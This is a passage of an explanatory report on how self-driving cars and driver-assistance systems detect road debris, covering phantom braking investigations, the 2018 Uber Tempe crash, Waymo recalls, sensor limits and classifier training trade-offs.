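*Phantom braking* is sudden braking for no good reason. Sometimes the car brakes for a harmless object, and sometimes for something that isn't an object, such as a shadow. The false-alarm rate used here counts only real objects, so it may underestimate how often cars brake needlessly.

The main danger of braking for a false alarm is being hit from behind. Lathi and Dingli's *PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)* describes a hypothetical case in which a self-driving lorry brakes hard for an empty plastic bag while a car follows closely. PlusAI, which develops such lorries, uses the case to derive a requirement that the perception software distinguish light, harmless debris from physical obstacles. The published requirement sets neither a recall rate nor a false-alarm rate, so it does not settle where the threshold should be.

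Most official US data on phantom braking concern driver-assistance systems rather than self-driving cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It counted about 25,900 reported incidents, including 1,182 complaints directly to the agency. Typically, a car on cruise control lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

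Tesla drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. Incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it did not rule out a safety defect.

Automatic emergency braking, which can brake much harder, has a more worrying record. According to Carrier Management (2024), by April 2024 NHTSA had received 2,876 complaints about false activations in an investigation of some 3 million Hondas, mainly Accords and CR-Vs. It also had reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that it said "may relate" to the alleged defect. In a separate investigation of 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, NHTSA listed three crashes and eight injuries.

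If the Teslas had the same rate of reported crashes per vehicle as the Accord and CR-V, they would have had about 11 reported crashes. They had none, which is consistent with milder false alarms doing less harm. The comparison is rough because the investigations covered different systems, periods and mileages, and many of the reports are unverified.

Heavy trucks have had similar problems. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes an NHTSA investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks that began in 2023. The agency had reviewed hundreds of reports of false activations, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* adds that some false activations brought the truck to a complete stop in its lane.

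Some false alarms come from a software fault rather than a low threshold. Paccar's safety recall, also reported by Land Line, covers more than 6,000 lorries whose radar software can revert to a default setting. The software then treats the radar as if it were mounted further left than it is, so the lorry may brake for objects in the next lane. Raising the threshold would reduce the needless braking, but it would leave the fault in place and cause the lorry to miss more real hazards.

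None of these investigations gives the number of needless braking events per injury, which the cost rule requires. Complaints omit most harmless braking events. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the US requirement for automatic emergency braking by two years and asked the public for data on false braking and its risks (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

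There is even less evidence from self-driving cars. Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting a fatal crash that March. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Needless braking would cause such crashes, but so would ordinary stops in front of inattentive drivers, and the report does not separate the two.

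False alarms can also lead engineers to make a car less ready to brake. A 2018 commentary on the technology website Hackaday suggested that Tesla gave its radar less weight than its cameras because the radar kept detecting signs, parked cars and lane dividers beside the road. This might explain why Teslas had hit stationary vehicles at speed, but it was the writer's inference rather than Tesla's account, and is much weaker evidence than there is about Uber.

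### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The NTSB reconstructed how the software had classified her:

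| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
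| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crosswalk, but it never classified her as a pedestrian anyway.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second "action suppression" for situations that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked the danger and looked for another path, while the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because of concerns about false alarms.

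After that second, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have hit her at about 27 mph, assuming the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond.

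The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking down at her phone. It also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture. The investigators wrote that briefly suppressing an action might be reasonable in a system that still produces false alarms, but that combining this with a design that didn't brake when braking could only reduce the impact made testing more dangerous.

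Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, in this case because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked.

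After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, preserved an object's movement history when its label changed, and gradually removed the one-second suppression. It also let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe.

A delay like Uber's would be even more dangerous when the object is debris on a motorway. The car approaching the dark shape at 110 km/h had 1.4 seconds at best, and the delay would use up most of that.

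### Waymo's 2026 safety recall

Avoiding one danger can also take a car into another. In June 2026, Waymo filed a safety recall with NHTSA for 3,871 vehicles that could drive on motorways without a driver. In April, its cars had six times driven past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes with active construction.

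Waymo attributed the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, failing to notice the roadworks, or both. The company restricted motorway driving and promised software changes, but had not deployed them when it filed the report.

The filing does not specify what the other hazards were or whether they were real, so it does not show that false alarms caused the incidents. It is still relevant to the cost rule, because C_false depends on the car's response as well as on the object. Swerving around a harmless tarp into a closed lane could be far more dangerous than driving over it.

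### Responses that cost less than hard braking

In doubtful cases, a car can respond mildly instead of ignoring the object or making an emergency stop. This lets it use a lower threshold without braking hard for every harmless object.

#### Slowing early

Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph detects an object 150 metres ahead that it can't confidently classify. If it keeps its speed, it has 2.2 seconds to decide whether to make an emergency stop at 6 m/s², by which time the object is 85 metres away. If it instead waits half a second and then brakes gently at 2 m/s² for three seconds, it slows to about 52 mph. This gives it 3.5 seconds to decide, by which time the object is 57 metres away and looks 1.5 times as large as it would at 85 metres.

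If the object turns out to be harmless, the car speeds up again and has lost less than a second. The driver behind has more time to react than in an emergency stop. Such braking would stay well within the European Union's limit for passable objects.

The cost rule can include this option. Let a needless emergency stop cost 1 unit and a miss 1,000 units. Suppose gentle slowing costs only 0.01 units when the object is harmless, and prevents half the harm when it is a hazard. Slowing is then worthwhile when:

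p × 500 > (1 − p) × 0.01

The mild option is worthwhile when p is above about 0.002%. Braking hard prevents the other half of the harm but adds another 0.99 units of loss if the object is harmless, so it is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.2%. Having the mild option lowers the threshold for acting at all and doubles the threshold for braking hard.

With d′ = 4 and hazards making up 1% of objects, the car would now slow down or stop for 99.98% of hazards and about a third of harmless objects. It would brake hard for 5.6% of harmless objects instead of 7.8%. At 99 harmless objects per 10,000 miles, it would slow down or stop needlessly about once every 300 miles.

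The calculation uses a single score for each object, but the car gets a better view as it approaches. Slowing early should therefore work better than calculated if the object is hard to recognise only because it is far away. It helps less if the object still looks ambiguous up close.

The Tempe crash shows that a car can brake gently if it responds early. Uber's car would have stopped before reaching the woman if it had started braking at about 2 m/s² half a second after first detecting her. In Volvo's simulation, slowing the car prevented most of the collisions by giving her time to walk clear. There was not yet a good reason to stop, but the software had detected something on the road that it could not label consistently.

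#### Changing lane and straddling

Changing lane early is another response with little downside if the next lane is free. The car loses almost no time and does not need to classify the shape as a tyre or a tarp. The downside is much greater if the car has failed to detect a vehicle beside it or, as in Waymo's case, enters a closed lane. There may also be no gap in traffic when the car needs one.

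Straddling the object takes even less time and does not require a free lane. But the car has to know the object's height and width accurately, because an error of a few centimetres can cause the object to hit the underside of the car. Straddling suits a flat object that the car can measure but not identify. A crumpled tarp is unsuitable because it might be covering something solid, and a loose object is unsuitable because it could move in the wind.

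#### Asking a remote assistant

Robotaxi companies also employ people who can look at a car's sensor data from a distance and help it decide what to do. Koopman considers these remote assistants essential for unusual situations, and sets four conditions for relying on them:

- The car has to recognise that it needs help. Over-confidence makes this difficult, since a car that is wrongly sure an object is harmless will not ask.
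- The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
- The company has to limit the assistant's own mistakes through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car may have no way to correct them.

Remote assistance is too slow to help a car avoid debris at high speed. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. In ten seconds, a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres, more than three times its stopping distance. The lidar on Uber's test car had a range of just over 100 metres, which a car at 65 mph covers in about 3.5 seconds. Even at 25 mph, a car travels 112 metres in ten seconds.

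The car therefore has to slow down or stop by itself before an assistant can help. On a quiet city street, it could wait in front of a collapsed box while someone checks whether the car can drive over or around it, so a false alarm would only delay the passengers briefly. Stopping in a motorway lane to wait for an answer would risk a rear-end collision, as phantom braking does.

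## Why a tarp and a tyre are hard to tell apart

Slowing down gives a car more time, but the extra time helps only if the car can find out whether the object is dangerous. This is difficult for some objects, such as a crumpled dark tarp and a strip of lorry tyre tread, each 15 cm high and 60 cm wide, lying on a motorway at dusk.

Suppose the tread weighs 10 kg and the tarp 1 kg. If a car hits the tread at 65 mph and accelerates it to that speed in a hundredth of a second, the average force is about 29,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-tonne load. The tarp folds on impact, so the push might last a tenth of a second, with an average force of about 290 newtons. That force is a hundredth as large because the tarp is a tenth as heavy and the push lasts ten times as long.

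A car's sensors can measure an object's height, but not its mass, its stiffness or anything hidden underneath. The software has to infer those from how the object looks.

### What the sensors record at 85 metres

A car at 65 mph needs about 85 metres to stop, so it has to judge the object from at least that far away. An object's height or width in pixels is the camera's focal length in pixels, times the object's actual height or width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 15 cm tall is 2,000 × 0.15 / 85, or about 3.5 pixels tall. At about 14 pixels wide, it covers roughly 50 pixels in all.

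Each pixel covers about 4 cm, so the grooves in the tread and the small folds in the tarp blur into a dark patch. Misplacing the top edge by one pixel also changes the estimated height by about 4 cm, enough to make straddling the object unsafe.

A stereo pair has to work with even smaller differences. If the two cameras are 30 cm apart and 1.5 metres above the road, the top of the object shifts by about 7.1 pixels between the two images. The piece of road just visible above it, about nine metres further away, shifts by 6.4 pixels. The software has to detect this 0.7-pixel difference to tell that the object stands above the road.

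Lidar measures distance directly, but its beams get farther apart with distance. Beams 0.1° apart are about 15 cm apart at 85 metres, so usually only one row of beams hits the object. A piece of tread 10 cm high would fall between two rows, and be missed, about a third of the time. If the beams are also 0.1° apart from side to side, the object produces about four points, which give only a rough estimate of its height. If one row hits the object 5 cm above the road and the next passes over it, the object could be anywhere from 5 to 20 cm high.

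The lidar may not record even those four points. Black rubber absorbs much of the laser light, and the signal returning from 85 metres is an eighth as strong as one from 30 metres. A dark tarp also absorbs light, and a glossy one can reflect it away from the sensor, so a weak return does not identify rubber.

The table repeats these calculations for other speeds. Each row shows the data available at the car's stopping distance when it brakes at 6 m/s².

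| Speed | Stopping distance | Pixels on the object | Lidar points on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 mph | 110 m | 30 | 2 |
| 65 mph | 85 m | 50 | 4 |
| 45 mph | 44 m | 190 | 15 |
| 25 mph | 16 m | 1,400 | 115 |

#### Radar and thermal cameras

Radar can help tell materials apart. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, while thin, dry plastic lets most of them through, which is why carmakers can mount radars behind plastic bumpers. Lorry tyres usually contain layers of steel wire under the tread, so a strip of tread may return a stronger echo than a tarp with nothing under it. Radar might also detect a metal toolbox that a tarp hides from cameras and lidar.

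A radar that can only separate directions 1° apart blends together everything across a width of 1.5 metres at 85 metres, so the echo from a tyre tread may merge with one from a drain cover. Measuring speed doesn't help much either, because the tread is as stationary as the road around it. According to Popular Science's *Why are 'driverless' cars still hitting things?*, radar isn't accurate enough to tell an old tyre from a living animal.

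Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, which depends mainly on their surface temperature. Thick rubber warms and cools more slowly than a thin sheet, so the tread may stay warmer than the tarp for a while after sunset. This difference is an indirect clue to mass, but it disappears once both reach the same temperature and can reverse in the morning, when the sun warms the tarp first. Thermal cameras also tend to have fewer pixels than ordinary cameras. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the object would fill less than two rows at 85 metres.

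These clues are physically plausible, but engineers would have to measure real debris at different distances and in different weather to find out how often either sensor can tell tread from tarp.

### Errors that more training can't remove

Suppose 900 harmless tarps and 100 pieces of tyre all produce identical measurements at 85 metres. A classifier that uses only those measurements has to give all 1,000 objects the same score. It can flag every object and produce 900 false alarms, or flag none and miss 100 hazards. Flagging half of them at random would flag about 50 pieces of tyre and 450 tarps.

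This is *irreducible error*, the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the same inputs. It comes from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (Dong, Papalia and colleagues, 2025) defines as inherent uncertainty that more data cannot reduce. Another million training examples would only help the classifier estimate more exactly what fraction of such objects are pieces of tyre (here, 10%). Classifiers also make other errors, which more or better training could fix.

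A classifier trained only for accuracy would label all 1,000 objects as tarps. It would be right 90% of the time but have a recall of zero. Under the cost rule with a threshold of 0.1%, the car should flag all of them instead.

### Evidence that can separate them

The error is irreducible only for a particular set of measurements, so a car can reduce it by getting closer, using another sensor or watching how the object moves.

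At 30 metres, the object fills about 10 rows of pixels instead of 3.5, and its outline may be clear enough to identify. But a car can stop within 30 metres only if it is travelling at about 36 mph or less. On a motorway, it would have to slow to about that speed before it could tell whether the object was safe to run over.

Another measurement helps more if its results differ more between tarps and tyres. Suppose 80% of the pieces of tyre return a strong radar echo, but only 5% of the tarps do. Suppose also that half of the tarps visibly flutter in the wind, while the software wrongly detects fluttering in 1 in 1,000 pieces of tyre. The table applies these invented rates to the same 1,000 objects.

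| What the car observes | Tarps | Pieces of tyre | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original measurements | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| A strong radar echo as well | 45 | 80 | 64% |
| A weak radar echo as well | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Fluttering as well | 450 | 0.1 | 0.02% |

A weak echo lowers the chance that the object is a piece of tyre to 2.3%, which is still far too high to ignore. To bring the chance of a hazard down from 10% to 0.1%, the evidence must be about 111 times as likely to come from a tarp as from a tyre. A weak echo is only about five times as likely to come from a tarp, whereas fluttering is 500 times as likely. The car could therefore treat the 450 tarps that flutter as harmless, but the other 450 lie still and remain ambiguous.

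If the object flattens or blows away when the car ahead drives over it, it is probably soft. This evidence often comes too late, though. At 65 mph, a car following two seconds behind is only 58 metres from the object when the car ahead reaches it. A three-second gap gives 87 metres, which still leaves almost no time to interpret what happened.

Brake lights or a swerve may come earlier, but they only show that the other driver was worried. The lack of a reaction doesn't prove the object is safe either, because the driver ahead may not have noticed it, and a lorry may pass over an object that would hit the underside of a car.

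### Is a tarp always harmless?

Even if a classifier recognised every tarp, its labels would not show which ones were safe to run over. A tarp can fall from a lorry with part of the load still wrapped inside, or blow onto a block of concrete and hide it. A loose tarp can wrap around a wheel and tear a brake hose, or fly up and cover the car's sensors.

Suppose one tarp in 50 is dangerous for reasons like these. A car that identified tarps perfectly but treated them all as harmless would drive into every dangerous one. At the 0.1% threshold, ignoring tarps makes sense only if fewer than about one in 1,000 is dangerous.

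The shape of a tarp can therefore matter more than the label "tarp". A flat sheet can't hide a concrete block, but one with a 15 cm hump might. Fluttering is also weaker evidence than the previous table implies, because the edge of a tarp can flap while a heavy object holds down the middle. The label "tyre" is just as imprecise, because it can mean a whole lorry wheel or a thin scrap of rubber that would do no damage.

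### Standing water and Waymo's flooded-road safety recall

Standing water is a similar problem, because water 5 cm deep can look the same as water 50 cm deep. A sensor 1.5 metres above the road views water 85 metres away at an angle of only about 1°, and at that angle the surface reflects most light like a mirror. Getting closer improves the view of the surface but may reveal little about the depth.

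Waymo filed a safety recall over this situation in May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that, on higher-speed roads, "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit and carried on at reduced speed.

The safety recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* reported that a flood swept a car away but nobody was hurt.

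In the recall formula, the incident counts as a detected hazard that the car handled badly. Slowing down was not enough, because a car must stop at the water unless it has confirmed that it can cross.

While it developed a final remedy, Waymo's interim remedy was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a greater risk of flooding. Weather is useful evidence because a patch of water is more likely to be deep after heavy rain, even if it looks the same to the sensors.

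Weather warnings can come too late, however. Later in May, Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that flooding in Atlanta had begun before forecasters issued a flash-flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times on one trip. She said it drove onto one flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with deeper water, although other cars were getting through more easily in the lane to the left.

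Those other cars were evidence that the left lane was passable, but the Waymo car apparently did not make good use of that evidence. It is unclear from Knudsen's account whether the software failed to detect the water, misjudged its depth or chose the wrong response.

In November, Waymo cars in San Francisco seemed to have the opposite problem. Several blocked junctions, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo stopped the service for a day. It paused the service again on 23 November ahead of more storms (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

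If the water was shallow enough to cross, the cars that stopped were responding to false alarms. The news reports don't give its depth or show whether the changes after April had made the cars more cautious. A car that can't measure depth will sometimes stop for shallow water or drive into deep water, wherever engineers set the threshold.

A detailed map might help. If a car knows the height of the road surface and can measure the height of the water's edge, it can calculate the water's depth. This would work for a dip under a bridge, but not if the flood had washed away part of the road.

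### Obstacles of equal height can carry different risks

Even an accurate height measurement is not always enough to tell whether an object is safe to drive over. Dong and colleagues studied off-road vehicles, for which an obstacle can be safe from one direction and dangerous from another. For example, a block with a ramp on one side and a sharp edge on the other can be safe to drive over only from the ramp side, though its height is the same from both.

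The SPARTA system uses a dense cloud of 3D points to predict how much an obstacle would deform a tyre at any angle of approach. It gives a probability for each of eight levels of deformation. The planner then averages the worst outcomes, so that a small chance of serious damage counts heavily.

In one simulation, the researchers filled half of a narrow passage with obstacles that were safe when approached from the vehicle's direction, and the other half with obstacles of the same height that were risky when approached that way. In another, vehicles started from 100 points and crossed a field with 1,500 randomly placed obstacles. The table compares SPARTA with two simpler methods.

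| What the method uses | Peak tyre force in the passage | Crossings of the field without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and angle of approach (SPARTA) | 1,426 N | 91% |
| Shape only | 2,937 N | 73% |
| Height only | 4,367 N | 73% |

SPARTA slowed the vehicle before the risky obstacles, while the simpler methods kept a constant speed because they assigned all the obstacles about the same risk. Driving slowly everywhere was not an adequate substitute, since halving the speed limit in the field from 4 to 2 m/s raised the success rate to only 79% for the shape-only method and 75% for the height-only one.

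The researchers also tested a small wheeled robot that could choose between two paths. One had a foam obstacle with its smooth side facing the robot, and the other had a virtual copy with its sharp side facing the robot. The height-only method chose the risky path in three of five trials, while SPARTA chose the safe one every time. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they illustrate how a planner that considers only height can go wrong.

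SPARTA would not solve the problem of the tarp and the tyre, because it uses only geometry. It would make the same prediction for a block of foam and a block of concrete with the same shape. It also relied on a point cloud the researchers had recorded in advance, and the simulated vehicles drove at less than 10 mph. A car on a motorway might have only four lidar points on the object when it has to decide.

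### The argument over cameras and lidar

According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, developers of self-driving cars agreed for nearly two decades that the cars needed several kinds of sensor to make up for each other's weaknesses. Tesla broke with this view in 2016. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar a "fool's errand" at the company's Autonomy Day in April 2019, as Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reported. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the core problem was visual recognition.

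According to a viewer's summary in the forum thread *Tesla Live Stream*, Karpathy argued that lidar returns only a few points from a plastic bag on the road, while a camera gives much more information for identifying it. The calculations for 85 metres support this, because fifty pixels, though few, are more likely than four lidar points to show whether an object is a tarp or a piece of tyre.

Another user in the thread, Animats, pointed out that a car can avoid solid objects without classifying them, as long as it recognises that they are not flat road. Animats added that lidar would be the straightforward way to measure road flatness when training a camera system to do this. Range data can show that an object stands above the road even if nobody has ever photographed one like it.

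Measuring height helps a car detect the tyre, but the crumpled tarp is just as high, so the car would brake for both. Identifying the tarp could prevent that false alarm, but only if the identification is reliable and nothing solid lies underneath.

The main objection to using cameras alone has been that software might not estimate distance well enough without lidar. Karpathy's answer to whether it could was an "unequivocal yes", according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). By then Tesla had removed radar from some of its cars, and Karpathy claimed that its vision system was a hundred times better than the radar.

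His view of distance estimation has some independent support. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, a researcher named Weinberger said the gap between cameras and lidar had narrowed. In 2019, he and his colleagues had made camera-based estimates much more accurate by converting them into the kind of 3D point cloud that lidar produces. But this doesn't show that a camera can measure a 15 cm object at 85 metres.

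Dark objects on a dark road are especially hard for a camera to identify, and their distance is harder to estimate, because the contrast is poor. Popular Science described a Tesla that hit a deer without braking. According to the driver, Tesla's driver-assistance software was in use. Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, suggested that the grey deer against grey pavement had produced a "feature-poor" image. He and another expert said that the software might also not have been trained on images of deer from that angle, so poor contrast may not have been the cause.

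Lidar supplies its own light and can measure a grey deer on a grey road, even at night. A strip of black tyre tread is harder for lidar to detect because the tread is low and reflects little of that light.

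## Where a trained classifier falls short

Even when the sensor data could separate a tyre from a tarp, the software still has to learn how to do it. An obvious approach is to train a *feature classifier*, a model that uses an object's features to give it one of a fixed set of labels. A simple version works like this:

1. People look at images of objects on roads and label each one "safe" or "unsafe" to run over.
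2. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, the features, which represent things like edges, texture, colour and shape.
3. The network combines the features into p, an estimate of the probability that the object is unsafe. Training adjusts the network to make the average error over all the images as small as possible.
4. In the car, the software flags every object whose p is above a fixed threshold.

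Engineers usually measure the network's error as *cross-entropy*. If p is the probability the network gives that an object is unsafe, an image labelled "unsafe" adds −ln(p) to the total error, and one labelled "safe" adds −ln(1 − p). An unsafe object adds about 0.1 if p is 90%, but 4.6 if p is 1%.

The two labels ignore the car's speed, but engineers can fix this by labelling objects separately for each speed range. The design's other weaknesses are harder to remove. Real driving software is more elaborate, but any system that learns from examples can have the same weaknesses.

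### Kinds of object missing from the training data

Some hazards are so rare that the training images include no examples of them. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that rare dangers could defeat a development process in which engineers drive, wait for failures and fix them. The problem arises when there are very many kinds of event that are each rare but together common, which is called a *long tail* (or heavy tail).

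*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average sightings of each kind during the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen during the test | Nearly all | About 1% |
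| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | Far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of object, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 successful repairs leave the car almost as unsafe as before. Repeating the same tests would not reveal the problem. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the "pesticide paradox": debugging software until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find.

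Road debris probably includes both common objects and a long tail of rare ones. Tyres appeared in 16% of the Michigan debris crashes that the AAA Foundation studied, so a classifier that recognised only common objects would still catch many hazards. Engineers can measure how much of the rest lies in the long tail.

#### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the number of objects that appear only once in a collection to estimate how often the next object will be of a new kind. If engineers collect 10,000 hazards at random from real roads, and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, then about 3% (300 / 10,000) of the hazards that cars meet next will be of kinds missing from the collection.

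If we remove one hazard at random from the 10,000, there is a 3% chance that the remaining 9,999 include nothing of its kind, because 300 of the 10,000 are the only ones of their kind. The next hazard on the road is compared with 10,000 others instead of 9,999, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 3%.

If the classifier catches every familiar hazard but only 90% of the unfamiliar ones, its overall recall is:

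0.97 × 100% + 0.03 × 90% = 99.7%

This is below the 99.9% to 99.99% recall that a car may need to match human drivers. To reach 99.9%, the classifier would have to catch about 96.7% of the hazards of unseen kinds, and to reach 99.99%, about 99.7%.

A larger collection lowers the 3%, but perhaps slowly. If the number of kinds found grows with the square root of the number of hazards collected, the share of hazards that belong to unseen kinds halves each time the collection quadruples. With 90% recall on unseen kinds, reaching 99.9% overall would take 90,000 collected hazards, and 99.99% would take 9 million.

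The estimate depends on how engineers define a kind. If "ladder" is one kind, few ladders will be unique, but if a bent aluminium ladder is a separate kind, many more will be. A useful definition groups objects that the classifier treats alike. The estimate also applies only to roads like those where the engineers collected the hazards, so they could learn little about debris in Norway from a collection made in Arizona.

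#### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

A situation can also be new even when every object in it is familiar. Koopman gives the example of a person standing with one hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and go once the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The equivalent for debris might be a ladder half under a tarp.

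For Koopman, an edge case is therefore anything that the training data under-represents, however ordinary it looks to people. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines it similarly, as an input whose probability under the training data is close to zero. The paper points out that an earlier classification counted traffic jams as anomalies, although BMW and Daimler sell systems that operate only in traffic jams.

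By this definition, an edge case stops being one when engineers add enough examples of it to the training set, but the car may still handle it incorrectly. Koopman cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that training one network to do the whole driving task makes bad behaviour harder to correct.

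### HazardNet and synthetic debris

If real examples are too rare, engineers can make artificial ones. *HazardNet* (Choe, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network trained on 20 computer models of debris could detect other kinds of debris in real images. The models included tyres, rocks, mattresses, logs and detached trailers.

The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, used a simulator to draw each model at random distances and angles, in random colours and materials. They pasted the results into real photographs taken in similar weather and at a similar time of day. Each object had to sit on the road in the car's path or next to it, and could not be hidden behind other traffic or float above it. They wanted the network to learn what debris has in common, which is that it is unusual and lies where cars drive.

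They made about 5,000 such training images. For comparison, they trained a second network on about 10,000 images of 30 real objects they had placed on private roads, and a third network on both sets.

The table shows each network's *mean average precision*, which averages precision over different levels of recall. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the object's true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

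| Training images | Test on synthetic debris | Test on staged real debris |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic debris | 97.8% | 35.4% |
| Staged real debris | 4.2% | 76.4% |
| Both | 97.1% | 80.5% |

The 35.4% is the best evidence on unseen kinds of object, because the researchers chose real objects that were not among the 20 models. The network detected some of them but did far worse than on synthetic debris. Most of its misses were distant objects, which a car on a motorway most needs to detect. Some of the "unseen" objects were also not very new, since they included folded cardboard boxes and the models included cardboard boxes.

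Adding synthetic images to the real ones raised the score from 76.4% to 80.5%. The staged scenes all came from a few venues, so the gain may not hold on other roads.

All three networks had a precision above 99% and a false-alarm rate below 0.06% on the staged debris, but these numbers do not measure whether a network can tell debris that is unsafe to run over from debris that is safe. HazardNet is meant to detect debris of any kind, and the staged objects included rubbish bags and stuffed animals. Flagging a stuffed animal counted as a success, although a car could run over most stuffed animals without harm.

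The experiment is three years old and used few models, so a larger and more realistic set might do better. But Koopman's argument also applies to synthetic debris, since engineers can only model objects they have thought of.

### Rare hazards barely change the average error

A classifier can also miss a hazard that is in its training data. Suppose a set of 100,000 images includes ten steel ramps and 50,000 harmless leaves. If the network gives each ramp a 1% probability of being unsafe, the ten ramps add 0.00046 to the average error. Lowering the probability it gives each leaf from 0.2% to 0.1% reduces the average error by about 0.0005. If the network can't improve on both, training will favour the small change on leaves over recognising the ramps.

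Choe and colleagues describe the same effect in practice. Networks trained on data with few construction trucks or little snow tended to fail on them, so the researchers balanced their images across road types, weather and times of day.

Another remedy is to give some errors more weight in training. If engineers multiply the error on every hazard by 1,000, an ideal network would give a p of about 50% to an object whose true probability of being a hazard is 0.1%. A threshold of 50% with weighting would then be equivalent to a threshold of 0.1% without it, so for such a network weighting has no advantage over lowering the threshold.

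Weighting particular kinds of hazard more heavily is more useful, because it can force a network of limited size to learn them. If the training set has ten images of ramps and each counts 1,000 times, together they matter as much as 10,000 other images. But the network may then memorise those ten images instead of learning what ramps look like, and a wrong label on any of them also counts 1,000 times.

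The choice of threshold can repeat the mistake. Choe and colleagues picked the threshold with the highest *F-score* on a separate set of images, which for the network trained on synthetic debris was 0.3. The F-score combines precision P and recall R with equal importance:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector with 99% precision and 90% recall has an F-score of 0.94, while one with 50% precision and 99.9% recall has an F-score of 0.67. Over 1,000 hazards, the first detector misses 100 and raises about nine false alarms. The second misses one and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the first detector's mistakes do about 50 times as much harm in total, despite its higher F-score. The F-score is suitable for comparing detectors in research, but a car's detection threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

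### Wrong labels

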